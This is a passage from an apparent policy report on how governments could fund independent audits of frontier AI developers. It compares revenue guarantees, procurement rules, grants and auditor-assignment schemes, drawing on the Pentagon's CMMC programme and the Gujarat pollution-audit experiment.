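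The government could prevent the worst abuse by fixing a minimum fee, say $2.2 million, and paying the remaining $600,000 of the agreed price for each buyer. With five buyers, it would pay $3 million a year and the auditor would break even. With two buyers, it would pay $1.2 million a year and the auditor would still lose $2.4 million. As Grillo and de Leon explain, a contract for difference moves price risk to the state and leaves volume risk with the seller. This suits a wind farm, but an auditor's main risk is volume. For an auditor with only two buyers to break even, the government would have to raise the agreed price to $4 million. If five buyers then came, the auditor would collect $6 million a year more than its costs.

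A revenue guarantee deals with the volume risk directly. Governments have made such promises in epidemics, when manufacturers cannot know whether a vaccine will still be needed once it is ready. *The devil's in the detail*, an appraisal of pandemic financing, explains that an advance purchase commitment can guarantee the price, the volume or both, and that guaranteeing both guarantees revenue. An advance purchase commitment binds the buyer to a particular supplier, whereas an advance market commitment is open to any supplier that qualifies, according to *"No Regrets" Purchasing in a pandemic*. A government that guaranteed an auditor's revenue would therefore have to choose the auditor first. *Option-based guarantees to accelerate urgent, high-risk vaccines* warns that governments have a poor record of picking winners and that negotiating the contracts can take a long time.

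For an audit market, the government could promise to cover the part of the auditor's set-up cost that its sales do not recover each year. With the symbols used earlier, and p as the agreed fee, the payment is:

payment = F / T − n × (p − c), or zero if that is negative

The set-up cost is $20 million over five years, or $4 million a year. At a fee of $2.8 million, each audit contributes $800,000 towards it. The government pays the rest, which is $4 million a year if no developers buy, $2.4 million if two buy, and nothing if all five buy.

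The auditor would have to show each year that it had kept its staff and secure facilities ready, and an independent panel would check that its completed audits met the standard. The guarantee would end after five years. It should cover only what the missing buyers would have contributed to set-up costs. If the government guaranteed the full $14 million that five buyers would bring in, it would pay $8.4 million a year when only two bought audits. Of that, $6 million would cover the cost of running three audits that never took place.

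The table compares the three instruments over five years. Developers pay $2 million an audit under the advance market commitment, $2.2 million under the contract for difference and $2.8 million under the revenue guarantee.

| Buyers each year | Advance market commitment | Contract for difference | Revenue guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | State pays nothing, auditor loses $20 million | State pays nothing, auditor loses $20 million | State pays $20 million, auditor breaks even |
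| Two | State pays $20 million, auditor breaks even | State pays $6 million, auditor loses $12 million | State pays $12 million, auditor breaks even |
| Five | State pays $20 million, auditor breaks even | State pays $15 million, auditor breaks even | State pays nothing, auditor breaks even |

The revenue guarantee is the best fit if developers value audits enough to pay for them but nobody dares to go first. The government also learns more from it than from a subsidy. If a developer pays the full $2.8 million, the audit is probably worth at least that much to the developer, whereas a purchase at a subsidised $2 million would not show whether the developer would pay the full price later. If audits are worth only $1.5 million to developers, nobody will buy at $2.8 million, and the government will have spent up to $20 million to learn that the price is too high.

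### Waiting developers, idle auditors and old methods

Developers may delay buying audits once they know that the government will cover the auditor's losses. They might hope that the auditor will cut its fee, or that the government will replace the guarantee with a subsidy. Each developer that waits costs the government $800,000 a year. If all five wait, taxpayers pay $4 million a year for no audits, which would be hard to defend in public.

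The government could make the guarantee conditional on early orders. If it took effect only after three developers had signed five-year contracts, the government would pay at most $1.6 million a year, or $8 million in total. Developers that signed early could lock in the $2.8 million fee, while later ones paid more. But if only two developers were willing to sign, there would be no guarantee and probably no auditor. Developers could still refuse to take part, and each refusal would matter more in a market of about seven than in the vaccine scheme, which India's late start held back even though 72 other countries were eligible.

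A guarantee should at least help the auditor resist pressure to lower its fee. Under a full guarantee, the government pays the auditor $800,000 for each lost sale, so the lowest fee worth accepting rises from $2 million to $2.8 million. This works only if the government calculates its payment as though every audit had sold for $2.8 million. If it used the actual fees, the auditor could give discounts at public expense.

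The same protection may also weaken the auditor's incentive to find clients. Under a full guarantee, it breaks even whether it carries out five audits or none, and doing none takes much less work. The usual remedy is to cover only part of the shortfall. If the government covers 75%, an auditor with no buyers loses $5 million over five years, so it has a reason to look for clients. It also has slightly less bargaining power, because it would now accept any fee above $2.6 million.

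Partial cover would still give an auditor most of the incentive to enter that full cover would. With 75% cover, the auditor that charged $3 million in the earlier example would lose $1 million with two buyers instead of $10 million, and would still gain $5 million with five. To break even on average, it would need only a one-in-six chance of five buyers, instead of two in three.

An auditor may also exaggerate its set-up cost to get a larger guarantee. British generators bid against each other, but an audit market with room for only one or two firms may not attract enough bidders for a competitive auction. The government could insist on seeing the auditor's accounts, much as MSF wants vaccine buyers to require cost information from manufacturers.

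But perhaps it should not bargain too hard. If each audit prevents $10 million of expected harm, as in the accident example, 25 audits are worth $180 million more than they cost. Overpaying by $100,000 an audit would use up only $2.5 million of that. Kremer and colleagues reason the same way about vaccine prices, but the argument is weaker here because clinical trials show how well a vaccine works, whereas nobody has measured how much harm a frontier audit prevents.

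Outdated methods are the most serious of these problems, because many of the auditor's tests would become obsolete before a five-year guarantee ended. ACEEE lists reduced adaptability as a drawback of long contracts for difference. Another problem is lobbying. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies may push for a specification that admits their own approach and excludes their rivals', and an established evaluator could do the same for the tests it prefers.

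The specification should therefore state what the auditor must find out and what access it needs, and leave the choice of tests open. An independent panel could revise the specification every year. The vaccine scheme is somewhat encouraging, since manufacturers developed cheaper multi-dose vials while the technical requirements were in force. Gavi also held back part of the fund for later entrants, although none won a contract until 2020. A small audit market may not have enough money to reserve some for later entrants.

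Keeping methods current would also cost more. If half of the auditor's investment lasts only two years and the guarantee covers renewals, the most the government could have to pay over five years rises from $20 million to $35 million. A guarantee that excluded renewals would cost less, but the auditor would have to pay for new methods itself and might keep using old ones for as long as the panel allowed.

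### The nearest published proposal

No one appears to have published a proposal to guarantee prices, sales or revenue for frontier AI audits. The closest is the Social Market Foundation's July 2024 plan for a British "market-shaping programme", which covers AI assurance technology in general, from security hardware to labels for AI-generated content. Auditing tools are one of its five areas.

The largest item is an initial £50 million for "pull mechanisms", such as prizes, milestone payments and advance market commitments, which pay out only when someone achieves a stated goal. The science ministry would first commission a study of which mechanism suits which technology, then set up a team of AI specialists, economists and contract experts to run the programme. Private donors would be asked to match public money, so that a £1 million prize might attract at least £500,000 from a donor. A further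 £10 million from the budget of the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) would go to seed grants for early research, along with free use of public computers.

The foundation's example is a £10 million prize for techniques that let a developer or auditor prove facts about a model, such as the presence of certain safeguards, without revealing private information. These techniques could lower the cost of giving auditors access, and so raise the private value of an audit. The plan cites a NASA competition for lunar landers, which paid out $2 million and drew $20 million of investment, as evidence that prizes attract other money.

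The plan does not guarantee auditors a price per audit, a number of audits or a minimum revenue. Its £50 million (about $67 million at the foundation's exchange rate) would be enough to set up three auditors like the one in the example, but the money would reward inventions. For lasting demand, the foundation relies on a three-year timetable for mandatory safety and security standards. It expects these standards to make companies buy assurance, much as emissions standards drove investment in climate technology.

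## Government as buyer: long-term contracts, procurement rules and grants

A revenue guarantee pays an auditor when developers do not buy audits. A government can instead buy audits itself through a multi-year contract, give developers vouchers towards the fee, refuse to buy AI from unaudited developers, or fund research into audit methods. Contracts, vouchers and purchasing rules support demand, while research grants support only supply, although they can reduce the number of buyers that a market needs.

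### What each route leaves behind

Suppose the government orders two audits a year for five years from the auditor in the earlier example, which spends $20 million to set up and $2 million on each audit. At $2.8 million an audit, the government pays $28 million for ten reports. The auditor breaks even if three developers also each buy an audit every year. But when the contract ends and the auditor has to renew its investment, it needs a fourth regular buyer. The most likely ones are the companies whose audits the government has been paying for, which are used to getting them free.

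With a voucher, the developer still decides whether to buy an audit. If an audit costs $2.8 million and is worth $1.5 million to the developer, the voucher must cover at least $1.3 million. Vouchers for five developers would cost $6.5 million a year, and the developers would stop buying audits when the vouchers stopped. Vouchers make more sense if developers underrate audits because they have never had one. A developer that tries an audit at half price and finds that it is worth $3 million will pay the full price next time.

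A purchasing rule costs the government little because developers pay for the audits, though they may recover some of the money in their prices. The rule raises what an audit is worth to a developer by the profit it would lose without its government customers. Suppose an audit costs $2.8 million and would be worth $1.5 million to a developer without the rule. If the developer makes $10 million a year in profit from government sales, it will buy the audit to keep them. If it makes only $1 million, the audit is worth $2.5 million to it, and it will give up the sales.

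A $10 million grant for tests and secure facilities would halve the auditor's set-up cost. The auditor could then break even with two buyers instead of four, each paying $3 million. The grant would not help if developers valued an audit at less than its running cost.

| Route | Who pays | What the money buys | What is left when support stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with an auditor | Taxpayers | Audit reports, and steady income for the auditor | A trained auditor with fewer customers |
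| Vouchers for developers | Taxpayers and developers | Part of the fee for audits that developers order | Developers that know what an audit is worth to them |
| Rule that government buys only audited AI | Developers, and taxpayers through higher prices | Audits of the government's suppliers | Only the demand that audits have earned on their merits |
| Grants for methods | Taxpayers | Tests, tools and trained researchers | Methods, until they go out of date |

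### What governments pay for now

British public money has mostly gone to the supply side of the market. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways to find and reduce the risks of highly capable AI. The first round of applications was due in spring 2026. In January 2026 the government announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, calls the centre a "central pillar" of the fund but does not say whether the £10.5 million comes out of the £11 million.

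If it does, only £500,000 is left for everyone else, about what the government awarded to four teams in a single 2024 competition for ways to audit AI for bias. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a database entry updated in late July, lists the fund as active but names no winners of an open round.

The new centre is meant to help businesses and researchers build assurance tools and bring them to market. This might reduce what an auditor spends on checking its own tests, but it would not bring the auditor customers. The fund also concentrates on the eight sectors in Britain's industrial strategy, where most companies use AI rather than build frontier models. Separately, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a programme of seed grants for 20 projects, worth up to £200,000 each and at most £4 million in total. The grants pay for research on protecting infrastructure and public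 services that use AI. The programme drew more than 300 applications, which suggests that Britain has too little money for the many researchers willing to do this work.

The roadmap also sets up a consortium to write a code of ethics for assurance professionals, define the skills they need and list the information they should be able to see. The government considered certifying audit processes and accrediting audit firms, but judged that the market was not ready. A purchasing rule will be hard to write until the market is ready, because the rule has to specify whose audits count. Certification can also be too slow for AI, since a frontier developer may replace its model before approval comes through. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and the cost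 put many firms off.

Singapore has come closer to creating demand with a pilot, launched by its AI Verify Foundation in February 2025, that introduces assurance firms to possible customers by pairing them with organisations using generative AI. The European Union has gone further by offering to pay for evaluation work. In 2025 its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. That is roughly half of what the auditor in the example spends on setting up. Tenders like this give evaluators paid work, but the work helps a regulator do its own job, and the income ends with the contract.

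In the United States, the government tests AI models itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or its predecessor since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) explains how such testing could become a condition of selling to the government.

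An executive order the following month added a classified process in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to "trusted partners". The partners get early access to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure, not to evaluate the model, and Tillipman describes no paid role for private auditors.

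The order makes participation voluntary and rules out a licensing regime. Tillipman argues that government purchasing can make it compulsory anyway. Congress could pass a law, the White House could change purchasing policy, or an official could give a higher score to bidders that participate. A scoring advantage can later become a minimum requirement. FedRAMP, the federal security check for cloud services, began as guidance, became a practical necessity for anyone selling to agencies, and eventually became law. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support AI evaluation on the platform federal agencies use to try out AI systems, so agencies have already begun to rely on a central tester.

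Such pressure would increase demand for CAISI's time rather than for private audits. Tillipman proposes instead that CAISI publish common methods and accredit outside assessors to do much of the testing, while the NSA contributes secret details of threats. Bidders would then have a reason to hire private assessors, as American defence contractors did under a cybersecurity scheme that ran into serious problems in 2026.

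### The Pentagon's outside assessors

Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to meet federal cybersecurity standards since 2017. For years, the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) largely relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the department's inspector general examined ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation.

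The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Contractors with less sensitive information would assess themselves. Many of those with more sensitive information would need a certificate from a private assessor every three years, and government inspectors would assess the most critical suppliers. Self-assessment began in November 2025, outside assessments were to follow on 10 November 2026, and the scheme was to cover all relevant contracts by November 2028.

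The prospect of the rule created a supply of assessors with hardly any public money. The department has a no-cost contract with The Cyber AB, the non-profit that accredits the assessor firms, and the firms invested at their own risk. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. The Cyber AB (2026) reported over 110 firms and 1,100 assessors by August 2026. This growth is the most encouraging part of this example for frontier audits, though a cybersecurity assessor checks a fixed list of 110 requirements and is much easier to train than someone who can test a frontier model.

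The scheme also shows that auditors may receive only a small share of what an audit costs. The department estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment, with roughly $31,000 going to the assessor and the rest to preparation, paperwork and staff time. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that a five-person company told Congress it had been quoted just under $200,000, including repairs to its systems.

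The Small Business Administration's estimate is much higher, at $593,800 per certificate. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the agency put the cost at about $388,600 for small businesses that may assess themselves. On those figures, about two-thirds of the expense would remain without an outside assessor. CSIS similarly says that some of the scheme's critics blame the assessment for the cost of security that contractors should already have had. A frontier developer could likewise blame its auditor for the cost of fixing weak protection of its model weights.

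The assessment firms' early revenue was modest. The Cyber AB says that about 2,000 contractors earned certificates between early 2025 and August 2026. At $31,000 each, those contractors would have paid $62 million, or an average of about $560,000 to each of 110 firms over roughly a year and a half. The true figure is probably higher because large contractors pay more, but the firms expected most of their income to come in the years when certificates would become compulsory.

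### Queues, idle assessors and a sudden stop

Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that experts believed the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors to cut waiting times and fees. One assessor firm advertised in KLC Consulting's *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck* that it was booking well into 2027. Redspin, another assessor firm, told ExecutiveGov that waits were not long and that its next opening was around November.

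ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck*, by contrast, describes assessors with plenty of spare capacity. The company, which sells compliance services, counted 125 certificates in February 2026 against capacity for 1,496, and put much of the blame on contractors who were not ready. If that capacity was real, assessors could have issued almost 18,000 certificates a year, more than the 16,000 that KLC projected for the busiest years. Both companies gain when contractors hurry, so neither number is very reliable. But a few well-known firms could be fully booked while assessors elsewhere are idle. An audit market can also stall because companies are not ready to be audited, and paying auditors more does not fix that.

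GAO warned in March 2026 that the Defense Department had not worked out what to do if there were too few private assessors. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO replied that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the scheme. The Pentagon's inspector general had also found weaknesses in how assessor firms were vetted. His proposed remedies, according to Mondaq's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*, include checking that each firm meets all 12 requirements before it starts work. A government that needs many auditors by a fixed date will be tempted to approve some too easily.

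On 13 July 2026, four months before outside assessments were due to become widespread, the department suspended that phase and began a 60-day review, citing mainly the cost to small businesses. On 3 September it ordered contracting officers to remove outside assessments from contracts, which is harder to reverse than a suspension, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms. The pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November, eight days after the planned start date.

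The Cyber AB says that assessor firms, about 80% of them small businesses, had already waited through a three-year pause for rule-making and could not survive another long one. It has an interest in saying so, but most of these firms hold no defence contracts through which they could recover their investment. An auditor that sets up because of a purchasing rule depends on a single customer's policy, much as the auditor in the example depends on a handful of developers. A government that wants private firms to invest in response to such a rule could offer a minimum contract, or compensation if it repeals the rule early.

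Demand did not collapse at once. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, which sells assessments. In that survey, 78.2% of contractors already had a certificate or were still working towards one, while 21.9% had delayed or slowed their efforts. The 78.2% includes both companies that had already paid and companies that might still pay, some of which may have expected the rule to return.

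Only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their own suppliers, and 39.5% had not decided. CSIS compares the primes' requirements to insurance, because an insecure supplier puts the primes themselves at risk. Banks or cloud companies that build on frontier models could similarly sustain demand for audits after a government loses interest.

Self-assessment looks no more reliable than it did before CMMC. Kiteworks, which sells compliance technology, surveyed 273 contractors just after the suspension. MeriTalk's *Report Finds Defense Contractors Unprepared for CMMC Compliance* says that 96% were confident their self-reported security score would survive a review, but only 60% reported having a current score on file. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in such a finding, but the gap is large.

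Meanwhile, the same department was relying more on private auditors in another field. Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* describes a memorandum of 14 September 2026 requiring the department to accept certification by independent public accountants in place of some of its own reviews of contractors' business systems. Many companies already employ such accountants for other reasons, so the department can use an existing market. CMMC, by contrast, required companies to buy something new, mainly for the department's benefit, which made it easier for people who wanted to cut red tape to attack.

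### A cheaper certificate in Britain

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, demands much less. A company answers questions about five basic protections, such as firewalls and software updates, and an outside body reviews the answers. For a higher grade, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the company's systems. The government requires a certificate for certain of its contracts, including some that involve personal data. A small company pays a few hundred pounds and must renew its certificate every year.

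The scheme has lasted more than a decade, yet only a small minority of British businesses hold a certificate. Certified companies make fewer insurance claims, but careful companies are more likely to apply, so the difference overstates the certificate's effect. British organisations with a turnover below £20 million can get £25,000 of cyber insurance with their certificate, which gives them a reason to renew even if they never sell to the government. An insurer could not include useful cover with a frontier developer's certificate so cheaply, because the possible losses are too large.

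Light audit requirements are easier to keep in place than demanding ones, so a government that wanted a rule for frontier AI that no supplier would oppose would probably choose something like an AAL-1 audit, in which the auditor largely trusts what the developer says. That would give auditors regular work but do little for the market in more rigorous audits.

### Developers that a purchasing rule does not reach

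Frontier developers can afford audits far more easily than small machine shops can, so the complaint that stopped CMMC would carry less weight. Tillipman points out that the leading American developers already sell to the federal government and want to sell more. Federal rules can also bind a developer that has no government contract of its own. The Energy Department's clause on "unbiased AI" binds subcontractors at every level, and a similar clause on audits could bind a developer whose model a cloud company or software firm resells to the government.

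The rule would not reach a foreign developer with no American public customers, or a company that earns most of its money from consumers and can do without government sales. Smaller governments have less influence because they buy less. Suppose only three of the five developers in the example care enough about government sales to buy an audit. Those three would each pay $3.33 million instead of $2.8 million, and the other two would pay nothing. A purchasing rule could therefore put the more cooperative developers at a disadvantage. A law requiring every developer to buy an audit would avoid this.

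A rule about products can also miss the riskiest systems inside a company that does sell to the government. Tillipman describes how federal rules on accessible technology changed the whole commercial market, because vendors found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to keep a separate line for the government. A frontier developer might instead have an auditor clear a restricted government version while it kept more dangerous models for internal use. An audit of the whole company would prevent this, but buyers usually ask for much less.

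With so few suppliers, the government may also be unwilling to enforce its own rule. It can replace a defence contractor that has poor network security with another machine shop, but turning away a frontier developer could mean doing without one of the best models. Officials would therefore be under pressure to grant a waiver.

Conversely, officials could use the rule against a company they dislike. In early 2026, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, the government called the company a supply-chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures. Published criteria and auditors from outside government would make such misuse harder. Tillipman objects mainly that the current American process has a secret threshold and gives developers no assured way to challenge the result.

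### Free testing by the state

A developer that can have its model tested by CAISI or AISI has less reason to pay for a private test. The developer pays no fee, may learn about threats that only governments know of, and can tell customers about the test. In the example, if free testing lowered the private value of an audit from $3 million to $2.5 million, five buyers would no longer be enough to keep the auditor in business, because it needs $2.8 million from each. The institutes also recruit from the same small pool of specialists as METR and the other private evaluators.

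But the institutes can also make auditing cheaper. AISI has published Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, and people who leave the institutes take their experience with them. If free tools and trained staff reduced the auditor's set-up cost from $20 million to $12 million, its break-even price with five buyers would fall to $2.48 million, just below the reduced private value. Whether the institutes displace private auditors or train them depends on how much they share and whether they offer developers the same service that auditors sell.

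The work of AISI and CAISI currently overlaps with only part of an audit. The UK government says AISI focuses on the security risks of advanced AI and on developers' own evaluations, not on assurance more widely. A private auditor could still examine a company's procedures and security. CAISI has also become less useful to outsiders because, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Tillipman cites, officials told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments while the new executive order took effect. Investors and insurers cannot rely on a test without seeing the result, so a private auditor that can publish its findings offers them something different.

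*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to find out when the state does the auditing itself. The cases include aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio devices and companies' annual reports. The paper rates each industry on how badly outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the auditor's information is and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. It also measures how far a few companies dominate the industry.

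Public bodies were more involved where these ratings were high. In aviation, officials help design the checks, gather the evidence and judge it. There are too many radio devices for officials to examine, so private bodies collect and judge the evidence while the state supervises them.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps. A government should first assess how dangerous and sensitive an audit is, then identify who has or could build the staff, skills and access to do it, and finally choose the auditor. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could handle audits of governance and security, and tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Public bodies might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United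 States.

The study describes what governments do but does not measure which regimes work best. Nine cases are also too few to show that high risk causes public involvement, since politics and history shaped each regime too. But the pattern is a problem for anyone who wants a private market in frontier audits. With only about seven large developers to audit, a private auditor struggles to cover its costs, while a public institute can handle the whole workload.

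If governments followed the advice strictly, private auditors would keep most AAL-1 work and audits of company procedures but lose much of the model testing at AAL-2 and above. They could still do some of that testing as contractors, because Stein and colleagues also consider state-appointed auditors suitable for critical work. Stein and colleagues suggest funding public institutes and outside auditors through a mix of taxes and industry fees, which would give auditors an income that did not depend on each developer's willingness to buy audits.

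### What subsidy law allows

In Britain, the Subsidy Control Act 2022 treats public support as a subsidy if it gives particular businesses an economic advantage and could affect competition, investment or trade. A government that buys audits it needs, at a market price and after open bidding, normally gives the auditor no such advantage. A revenue guarantee on terms no private investor would offer probably does give an advantage, and so does a voucher for a developer. The public body must then show, among other things, that the subsidy addresses a problem such as a market failure, is no larger than necessary and changes what the recipient would otherwise have done.

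The harm that AI accidents could do to outsiders is a good example of a market failure. Showing that a subsidy changes behaviour is harder, because a developer may accept a voucher for an audit it would have bought anyway. A guarantee that covers only the shortfall left by missing buyers, like the one described earlier, is easier to defend as no larger than necessary.

Small subsidies are exempt from most of these duties. A British business can receive up to £315,000 over three financial years under this exemption, or about $420,000 at the Social Market Foundation's exchange rate. That would pay for one of the cheaper AAL-1 audits every three years, far too rarely to keep the findings current. The EU's equivalent limit is €300,000 over three years, and larger aid generally needs an exemption or the European Commission's approval. The United States has no comparable general law on domestic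 subsidies.

In Britain, public authorities must also refer the largest subsidies to the Subsidy Advice Unit, which publishes an opinion but cannot block them. A competitor can challenge a subsidy before a tribunal, and an auditor that failed to win the only revenue guarantee on offer would have a strong reason to do so. An advance market commitment open to every auditor that meets the standard would be easier to defend.

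## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A subsidy can pay for more audits without making them useful. Under the usual auditee-pays model, the developer picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

Public money can strengthen that reason. In the running example, each audit sold at $2.8 million contributes $800,000 towards the auditor's set-up costs. An auditor that loses a client for four years because of a harsh report gives up $3.2 million. If the government added $1 million to every fee, the same report would cost the auditor $7.2 million. A revenue guarantee has the opposite effect, because the government makes up part of the loss. With 75% cover, losing the client would cost the auditor only $800,000. But the guarantee gives the auditor no reason to work hard, and the auditor could still skip half the tests and keep the savings.

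There is some evidence that credit ratings depend on how valuable the client is to the agency. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors, and found that the ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from pollution control in India.

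### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. The plants hired and paid the auditors, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors had to visit each plant three times a year, and an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. For the fees plants paid, many auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported.

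Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The researchers assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.

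In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Late that year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

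| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and repeat readings, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | About 0.09 too low |

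Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59% of plants above it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the economists' own research network, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall came from water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants also influenced the average, and the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped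 the highest 1% of readings.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because mainly the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

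The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, because unsupervised auditors would keep the extra money or pass it back to their clients. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an inspection was reasonably likely. A government that only raised auditors' fees could therefore expect little improvement.

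The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the comparison a straw man, arguing that auditors chosen and paid independently would obviously do better than auditors hired by the polluter. The blogger added that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small works such as school buildings. One could predict the direction of the result but not its size, and the blogger accepted that the study helped overcome resistance inside the regulator.

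Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors can influence who audits whom. Plants now pay a fixed fee. 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the study, says academic auditors recheck the work under the new scheme but does not mention an accuracy bonus. 3ie attributes the reform partly to local politics, because courts were already supervising pollution control and even the plants and auditors agreed that the old system had failed. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports whether false readings stayed rare after the experiment.

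### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms to choose from in its first year, while the market for rigorous frontier audits may support only one or two. Drawing lots between two auditors would still stop a developer from picking the more lenient one. But the government would struggle to threaten a bad auditor with exclusion if that would leave the other with a monopoly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets care more about their reputations, but add that recent American history shows this concern is not enough without supervision.

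An auditor also needs much more time to understand a frontier developer than to understand a textile plant. Duflo and colleagues recommend assignments of more than a year where learning a client's business is expensive. With longer assignments, the developer would have to explain its systems less often and share its secrets with fewer people.

Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI. Two good AI auditors may choose different tests and disagree about what the results mean, whereas two technicians who measure the same chimney in the same way should get similar numbers. The developer may also have changed the model between audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor with equal access repeat an audit. The developer would need to keep an exact copy of the model and safeguards that the first auditor examined.

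A supervisor could also plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which the employer randomly changes something and sees whether the worker reports it. For an AI audit, the supervisor could have the developer hide a known weakness in a test copy of the model, or remove a required approval from a set of documents. An auditor that missed the fault would have to explain why. Planted faults would make it possible to pay auditors for accuracy without a meter to check their findings, although they only show whether an auditor finds the kinds of faults the supervisor thought of.

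AI companies would still control auditors' access to their models if public money paid for the audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions to keep access to future models. A publicly paid evaluator could feel the same pressure. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

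The law in Gujarat also required the plants to be audited. A plant that filed no audit risked closure, although about 30% of the plants in the study still did not file one in the first year. In a voluntary scheme, an AI developer that is assigned a strict auditor can withdraw. Even if the developer stays, an honest report may change little unless a regulator, customer or insurer acts on it.

### Who else could pay

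Brundage and colleagues list four alternatives to the auditee-pays model: insurers, an industry levy, a pool run by a regulator, and business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors. They recommend none of them because there is little evidence on how well these options work, with the Gujarat study one of the few exceptions. They still call for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

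Insurers have the clearest reason to want an accurate report, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares only about losses it covers, so it may give little attention to a catastrophe that its policy excludes.

Customers such as banks and hospitals also want to know whether a model is safe to use, and they could share the cost. A $2.8 million audit would cost a thousand customers $2,800 each. Getting them to pay would be difficult, because each could wait for the others to pay and then read the public summary. Customers would also want to know about faults that affect their own work, and might not care how well the developer guards an unreleased model.

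A regulator's pool would come closest to the Gujarat scheme. The regulator could collect fees from developers, choose the auditors and set the scope of audits to protect the public. But auditors would then depend on officials, who would face the same political temptations as under a purchasing rule. An industry levy would give politicians less influence over the money and developers more, so its independence would depend on who ran it and whether companies could stop paying.

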